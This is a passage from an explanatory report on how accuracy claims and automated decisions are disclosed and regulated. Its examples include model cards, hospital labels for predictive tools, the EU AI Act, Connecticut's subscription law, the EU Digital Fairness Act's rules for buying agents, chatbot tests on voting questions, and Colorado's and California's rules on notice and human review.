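Unlike the Workado order, the settlement requires Pieces, if it advertises such a rate, either to disclose what the rate means and how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing in line with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell hospitals about known limitations of its products. A hospital that knows the definition can ask whether it covers omissions, and can check a sample of summaries itself. Someone with a $49 subscription would find the same information much harder to use, though a journalist or a rival company could use it on their behalf.

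### Model cards

The rules on false advertising apply only when a company makes a claim. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, proposed that developers routinely publish a short document with each model, covering its intended uses, the data behind it and its test results. Developers would report the results separately for the groups of people and the conditions that matter for the model's use.

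One of their sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. An average over everybody would have hidden the difference. The measure is the share of positive results that are false, as in the last column of the table about essays.

The Norwegian students' detectors also had a card, hosted on Hugging Face. It lists the 98% results under "in-domain" performance, meaning performance on the kind of text the model learned from. A company planning to use the model on marketing copy should have taken this as a warning. The card also shows how much the training data mattered. Another version of the same model, which the students trained on Wikipedia introductions and half as many abstracts, scored 0.83 on abstracts instead of 0.98. This score combines the share of AI texts a detector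 catches with the share of its accusations that are right.

But the card doesn't include the 74.5% result, which the students published separately and which Workado's customers most needed. Few of those customers would have seen the card anyway, because Workado's advertisements didn't mention where the model came from. A model card informs the company that picks the model, and the final customer gets that information only if the company passes it on.

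Many model cards leave out performance altogether. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that, across 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. This is understandable, since a developer already knows how it trained a model, while a good evaluation takes extra work and may produce embarrassing results.

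There is some evidence that people notice the cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. The increase doesn't show that anyone read the test results or chose a better model because of them, because a long card may just make a model look well maintained.

### Labels for predictive tools in hospitals

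In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring something like a model card for some hospital software. Developers of federally certified electronic health record systems must give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the patient data it takes in, how the developer tested it for validity and fairness, and how often the developer updates it.

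The label is for hospital staff, and patients don't receive it. A developer can mark some items as unavailable, including results on data from outside its own tests, which may be the results a hospital most needs.

Epic, a large American supplier of health record systems, reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The score is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the tool on about 38,000 stays at their hospital, where it scored 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, partly because sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays.

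Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the adjustments a hospital should make before using the tool, which may explain some of the gap. It also means that the advertised performance was what a hospital might reach after making those adjustments, and this is worth stating next to the figure. Doctors in Michigan could not have learned how well the tool would work on their wards from a label giving Epic's own score, even if the label was accurate and complete.

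Epic's documentation was also incomplete. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documents for 12 of its prediction models with published reporting guidelines and found that the documents typically covered well under half of the relevant items. A compulsory list makes such gaps visible, because a developer has to leave an item blank or write that it has no information.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the list, as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on software developers. Without the list, hospitals would have to demand the same information in their contracts. A large teaching hospital with its own data scientists could probably get it, but a small rural hospital would lose more because it has less bargaining power and fewer people who could run a test like Michigan's.

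### Accuracy figures under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The instructions that come with the system must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The EU has postponed these duties along with its other rules for high-risk systems.

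A lender that buys a scoring system will therefore receive accuracy figures from the developer. The Act doesn't require the lender to pass them on to the people it scores. It also sets no minimum accuracy, and the developer can largely choose which measure to report. The seller of a fraud detector could report that it was right 95% of the time, and the buyer would have to know to ask how many of its alerts were false.

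The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of most systems listed in Annex III to enter their instructions for use in a public database. Developers of systems for law enforcement, migration and asylum are exempt from publishing them. A borrower who was refused a loan could in principle look up how accurate the lender's system was supposed to be. She would need to know the system's name, and she would have to work out what the figures meant for someone like her from instructions written for banks.

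Most consumer products fall outside Articles 13 and 15 because they are not high-risk systems. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with recipes or holiday plans gets no accuracy figures under these articles.

### Subscriptions that can change after purchase

An accuracy figure can also go out of date while a customer is still paying for the product. AI companies often replace the model behind a product or limit how much each customer can use it. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) describes a new Connecticut law that treats such changes as part of the agreement with the customer. Since 1 October 2026, companies selling certain generative AI subscriptions have had to disclose the main terms in writing and get the customer's written acceptance before each purchase or renewal.

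The terms include limits on creating or altering images, transcription, and tokens, the pieces of text companies count to measure use of a language model. A company must also disclose whether it keeps the right to restrict access, remove functions, or reduce the quantity or quality of a feature during the subscription. The state's attorney general can enforce the law as a rule against unfair or deceptive trade practices.

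Usage limits are easy to compare. If one plan includes 20 hours of transcription a month and another 50, a customer who records six hours of interviews a week can see that the first is too small. Disclosures about quality are less useful. Suppose a company moves its subscribers to a cheaper transcription model, and mistakes rise from 4 in every 100 words to 9. The original terms might have disclosed the company's right to do this, but the customer would have accepted them without learning how accurate the service was when she signed up or how much worse it might get.

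If every company keeps a broad right to reduce quality, the disclosure won't help anyone choose between them. It could still help a customer who complains later, because a company that disclosed no such right will have trouble defending a sudden drop in quality, but the customer would need evidence of the drop. A company that published results from the same test every month would make the drop much easier to show and would give new customers a figure to compare.

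### Assistants that buy things

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, covers a different gap in what consumers know, namely whether an AI system that shops for them has a reason to favour particular sellers. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add new rules on matters such as addictive design and influencer marketing.

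Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains the proposed rules for software that can make contracts without a human stepping in. Under Article 26, a consumer using such an agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only purchases that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above a certain amount, or let the agent buy without asking. She could change her choice at any time.

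If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this to the user and get her confirmation, whichever setting she had chosen. For example, even if she lets an agent reorder printer ink on its own, it would have to ask her before buying from a shop that pays the provider a commission on ink. Legal 500 points out that this favours providers that rely on subscription income, since their agents could act alone more often.

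A consumer who is told about a commission knows to be careful, but not how much the commission costs her. The agent might have recommended the same shop anyway. She would find it more useful to know that the same ink was €6 cheaper elsewhere. If she is asked for confirmation often, giving it could also become a habit, like accepting cookies on a website. These requests are still better than a notice in the terms of service, because they come when she can refuse.

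The provisions that William Fry describes cover whom the agent serves, not how often it orders the wrong cartridge. False claims about its error rate would come under the rules on misleading practices, which the European Commission plans to carry over from the existing directive. Those rules already cover false statements about a product's expected results and about tests of it, so a European company that advertised a detector the way Workado did would probably be breaking them. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on the proposal, and the new rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

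### Testing chatbots on voting questions

For many AI products, the only figures that buyers can compare come from outsiders who test several products in the same way. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six chatbots this way before the US midterm elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*).

For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, on subjects such as registration and postal voting, and five loaded questions based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first compiled complete answers from official sources. An AI model looked for possible mistakes and omissions in the models' answers, and seven analysts then graded them. The table shows how many answers to the ordinary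 questions were accurate and complete.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

A voter could use this table to choose a chatbot. Overall, the models gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish, so an English score could badly mislead a Spanish-speaking voter. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include this kind of breakdown.

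In English, 16% of answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. Many of the incomplete answers had the main fact right but left out something like a deadline, which could lead to a rejected ballot. DeepSeek's model relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers, and Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The models did much better on the loaded questions, and none endorsed a false claim more than 4% of the time.

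The sources a chatbot cited were a poor guide to the quality of its answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did similarly well in English although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Muse Spark's answers were wrong about as often when they cited social media as when they didn't. Voters can still open an official link and check the answer there.

de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so the chatbots might do better elsewhere. They asked each question only once in each language, although a model can answer the same question differently the next time. Each English score rests on 150 answers, so the gap between Grok and Muse Spark comes to about eight answers and could easily be chance. The gap of 23 points between GPT-5.5 and Grok is much harder to dismiss.

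The researchers also tested five of the six models through interfaces meant for software developers. The apps that voters use may have extra instructions and election safeguards, so they might give better answers, which is a fair reason not to treat the scores as exact. The companies are in the best position to check, since they could run the same questions through their own apps and publish the results.

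How a tester defines failure can change the result more than the choice of interface. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, nearly 36% of answers contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 6% of English answers were wrong, 12% were wrong or outdated, and 29% fell short in some way. Any of these figures, from 6% to 90%, could be reported as the failure rate of AI chatbots on elections, although the two studies used different questions and model versions, so their results should not be expected to match.

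Companies can exploit this uncertainty, but they also have reason to ask about it. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by saying it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The request is reasonable because a score means little without the questions and the grading rules. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their answers and grades to researchers who ask for them, which makes their figures easier to dispute and to trust. The FTC could have given Workado's customers similar access by keeping the requirement that the company post its evidence.

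Independent tests can go out of date quickly. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study in which Google's AI search results changed while the researchers were still collecting answers. From about 2 February 2026, Google replaced written summaries with lists of links for some topics, and more often for questions about elections. Anyone who used the earlier results to judge the product would have been judging something that Google had partly stopped offering. When the researchers asked the AI system why the results had changed, it mentioned accuracy but also making AI search more profitable, though a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions is weak evidence of Google's motives.

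## Notice, correction and human review in Colorado and California

Published error rates help people choose between products, but refused applicants seldom chose the system that assessed them. From 1 January 2027, new rules in Colorado and California will give them other protections, including notice that an organisation uses an automated system and, in many cases, human review of the decision. Both states rely heavily on the reviewer to correct mistakes.

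### What Colorado repealed

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. To prevent discrimination by algorithms, legislators required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to manage the risks and assess the systems' impact. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), when Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he called for changes because it was so complex. The state never put the law into practice. The official record of its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the Senate passed the new bill by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

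The new Act drops the risk management programmes and impact assessments and concentrates on what companies tell people and what people can ask for. People who never ask lose the most from this change. A company that has to test its model for discrimination may fix a fault before it affects any applicant, but a right to a review helps only people who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it.

Discrimination remains illegal, and people can still sue over it under Colorado's older laws. The new Act divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to the part each played in the discrimination. But if neither has tested the model, the person suing may have to find the evidence herself.

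### Which decisions and systems count

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to refusals and to prices or terms bad enough to keep someone from getting the service, such as an unaffordable interest rate.

The Act covers a system if it processes personal data, computes an output such as a score, and "materially influences" the decision. Even the three-feature loan formula would qualify. The same formula might be exempt if a lender kept it in a spreadsheet for its staff to analyse, because the Act excludes such spreadsheets unless they use machine learning.

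An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The 2024 law's test was whether the system was a "substantial factor", and law firms disagree about which test covers more. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the new threshold may be lower. ZwillGen considers the new test somewhat narrower, because the old one covered outputs that were merely capable of changing the result. Both could be right, since a score that counts for very little may now be enough, but only if it affected the outcome.

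The Act excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in these decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. If a loan officer pastes an application into an ordinary chatbot and asks whether to approve it, the exclusion probably doesn't protect the lender, whatever the chatbot's terms, because the officer intends to use the answer. Developers owe documentation only for systems they sold or set up for such decisions, so the lender would have to explain the chatbot's role without the developer's help.

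The Act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information. A summary that leaves out an applicant's savings could lead a lender to deny her a loan, just as a low score could, but the Act would give her no right to be told about it.

Health care providers in Colorado are mostly exempt too, and only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A hospital's model rated Yaojun as high risk because he was vegan, and he would have no right under the Act to find out why.

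### What a refused applicant can ask for

A lender has to tell people that it uses a covered system before the system influences a decision about them. A prominent notice near the application form is enough, but many applicants will click past it.

If the lender refuses the applicant, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain her rights and how to ask for more information. On request, she can get the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details.

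She won't learn from the version number that her debt counted against her. Such details are more useful to a lawyer or journalist who wants to know whether the same product has refused other people in similar circumstances.

The Act doesn't expressly require the company to give its reasons. This makes little difference to the loan applicant, because federal law already requires lenders to give her the principal reasons, and they can put everything in one letter. A job applicant usually has no such federal right. An employer could tell her only that it used an automated system to rank candidates and did not select her for an interview, then argue that it had described both the decision and the system's role.

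She can also ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct mistakes in it. The Act doesn't require the company to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the lender has recorded her debt as 8 when it is 5, she can have the debt corrected, but she can't simply demand a better score than 0.8.

That distinction is sensible when the lender can recalculate the score from the correct debt. It works less well when a company uses another company's score as an input. If the lender's model uses a credit bureau's score, for example, the lender can treat that score as something it needn't correct, and the applicant has to go to the bureau.

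The company may withhold trade secrets, but it has to tell her that it is withholding something. The Colorado Act doesn't provide for anyone to check the company's claim before it withholds the information. In the European Union, when a company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must decide how much the person sees.

Finally, she can ask for a human review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act doesn't define that phrase.

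### Reasons, inferences and scores in the draft rules

The Act requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on these notices and rights by 1 January 2027. The first formal draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. It would fill the largest gap in the Act by requiring every covered company to state specifically and accurately the principal reasons for an adverse decision. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to the company's internal standards would not. Employers, landlords and schools would have to meet a standard much like the one American lenders have worked under for decades.

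When a reason rests on an inference, the draft goes further than the federal credit rules and would require the company to say what it inferred and from which data. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because of her socioeconomic status, which it inferred from her work history and location. She would learn both the inference and its basis, which would help her challenge the decision. A lawyer would want to know whether location was a proxy for race.

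If the reason was a score, the company would have to disclose the number. The draft gives the example of a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit because a system put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. The tenant still wouldn't know what score would have got her the normal deposit, or how much each item counted. The company could, but wouldn't have to, tell her how its scores are distributed among other people.

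Two more provisions deal with common causes of refusal. If a single fact led to automatic rejection, such as an income above a programme's limit, the company must name that fact. If the refusal was due to missing information, the company must say what was missing.

A company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. The CFPB took this position on credit in its withdrawn 2022 circular, but in Colorado it would have the force of a rule and would also apply to hiring and housing. Like the CFPB, the department sets no standard for how accurate an explanation from a tool such as SHAP must be.

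The draft would also make it easier to correct data. On request, the company would have to hand over all the personal data it used, including the final score. If the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that the data is wrong would be enough. Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt ratio in her records, might then need no other evidence. Where possible, the company would have to suspend the adverse decision until it had dealt with the correction. If she asked for reconsideration, it would have to decide again using the correct data.

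### Objections from business and consumer groups

The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the changes and objected to much of the rest.

One dispute is about how to tell whether a system influenced a decision. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the department asked for views on two standards. Under the October draft, the law would presume that the system influenced the decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision agreed with it. The company could rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that its employee had independently examined substantial information.

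The Chamber objects that a manager's agreement with a system doesn't prove that the system influenced the manager, since a careful manager and an accurate system will often reach the same conclusion separately. This is true, but only the company knows how its managers work, so it is reasonable to ask the company for the evidence. Without a presumption of influence, an applicant would have to prove how the company's managers reached a decision she didn't observe.

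The Chamber also wants companies to disclose only the kinds of data behind a score, not the score itself, because people might use scores to work out how a model operates. One person's score reveals very little about a model of any size, though pooled scores would reveal more. Lenders already have to disclose the credit scores they rely on.

The Chamber's complaint about data sources is stronger. The October draft would require companies to identify sources by name, and would presume that they know where their suppliers' data came from. A small employer that buys hiring software may not know which data broker the vendor used, or where the broker got its records. But an applicant can't correct a mistake at its source without knowing what the source is. As a fallback, the Chamber suggests that companies name whoever supplied the data to them directly, which would at least give the applicant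 somewhere to start.

Businesses are also worried about timing. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws at the public hearing on 26 October.

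Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the Act. After the October hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said that deployers could use some of them to evade responsibility. The department's power to fix this is limited because some of the wording, such as "commercially reasonable", is in the Act itself. The attorney general can define those words but not delete them.

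### Who could enforce the Act in January

The department is behind its own timetable. It planned to circulate the revised draft by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), but did so about two weeks late. No final rules had appeared by early December. The Act takes effect on 1 January even if the rules aren't final, but without them a rejected job applicant will have no clear right to the reasons for the rejection.

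Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so applicants can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must report on enforcement each year from January 2028, but this requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so there may be only two reports.

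A lawsuit makes enforcement even less certain. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for now, and the court made this an order. As quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same session. It bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October.

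If the court hasn't ruled by January, companies will have duties that nobody can enforce. As worded, the order also seems to prevent anyone from punishing violations from that period later, because its protection depends on when the violation happened. An employer that ignored a rejected applicant's request in January might therefore never face consequences under the Act. Many companies will probably comply anyway, since the protection could end two weeks after a ruling.

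### California's alternative

California's rules, which implement the state's existing privacy law, are already final and take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison written for the privacy profession's main association, describes the two sets of rules as overlapping but not identical. The table lists the main differences.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
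| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits, unless exempt | Businesses with roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Role of the system | Materially influences the decision, even if a person makes it | Makes the decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice before use | That the organisation uses a system, and how to learn more | Also how the system works, what data affect its output, and the person's rights |
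| Explanation | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a description of it and of the system's role | On request, the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used it |
| Another way to a decision | Human review, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Correcting data | A specific right, which excludes predictions and scores | Only the general right in the state's privacy law |

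California gives the people it covers more information than Colorado does. They can ask for the system's logic, including its parameters and the output it produced about them, whether or not the decision went against them. The notice they receive before the system is used is also detailed enough to help them decide whether to let it assess them.

The opt-out is the most unusual right, because people can use it before any harm is done. A tenant who expects software to misread her irregular income could ask the landlord to assess her application another way. But the business can offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. It doesn't have to offer either for some hiring and admissions systems, if it uses them only to assess how well people would perform and they do this without unlawful discrimination.

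Many people will fall outside California's rules. The rules don't cover a landlord with a modest income and few tenants, or a large landlord that puts a qualified person in charge of each decision. That person must know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the landlord's manager meets these requirements, the tenant has no right under these rules to a notice, an explanation or an appeal.

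The same landlord would probably be covered in Colorado, because the manager might still give the score some weight. ZwillGen points out that a company there could try to argue that a system has no material influence if someone independently reviews every output, an argument a company wouldn't need in California.

### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is demanding on paper. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. She must also know the system's purpose and limitations, what kinds of data it uses and which factors mainly produced the output, and she must "not default to the system output".

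A company can give a reviewer training, authority and access to files, but it can't easily tell whether she confirmed a refusal because she thought it through or because she deferred to the system. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment followed a biased model even though they had medical training, the patients' X-rays and complete freedom to disagree.

Involving people doesn't guarantee that automated decisions are correct. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud, and the state wrongly accused thousands of claimants even in cases where a person had played some part. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a later state review found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 findings with some human involvement. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the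 gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed.

The evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff on a child welfare hotline there use a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. A software fault made the system show them some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped.

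Appeals can also reverse a large share of the decisions appealed. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 private insurers in the US Medicare programme wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. The figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. People probably appealed mainly when they had a strong case or new documents, so the refusals nobody appealed may have been wrong less often.

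Out of every 1,000 of those refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. Nobody appealed the other 883, so they were not looked at again, and even an excellent reviewer could not have helped the people affected.

Colorado's August draft contains some sensible precautions against deference by reviewers. Where feasible, the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer may not use an automated system for help, and must give reasons based on the evidence in the case, not the system's general logic. The company must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) says these deadlines match California's.

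The draft would also define "commercially reasonable". A company would weigh factors including the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the likely value and cost of a review, the company's size and the availability of reviewers. It would have to show with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the law would presume that the person should get a review.

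One of the draft's examples undermines this. A shop refuses a customer its credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the limit, and confirms the refusal without examining any other evidence. This appears to conflict with the Act, which defines a meaningful review as one that considers the relevant primary evidence. Such a review also doesn't help the customer if the system worked as designed but the limit was wrong for someone like her.

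The loan applicant could get a better review if she told the lender what its formula left out. Under the draft, a reviewer who learns that a system lacked important information should usually consider that information. If she writes that she has 20,000 in savings, the reviewer should look at her bank statements. If she only calls the refusal unfair, the reviewer might just confirm that 0.8 is less than 1.0. But she may not think to mention her savings, because a letter that lists only the reasons for her refusal won't show that the formula leaves them out.

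Companies would have to keep a record of each review, including whether the reviewer changed the decision. The attorney general could use these records to find companies that never reverse a decision. But a company's reversal rate could reflect how carefully it made the original decisions rather than how well it reviews them. A company could learn more by slipping a few applications with known mistakes into its reviewers' ordinary cases and counting how many they catch. Neither the Act nor the August draft requires such a test.
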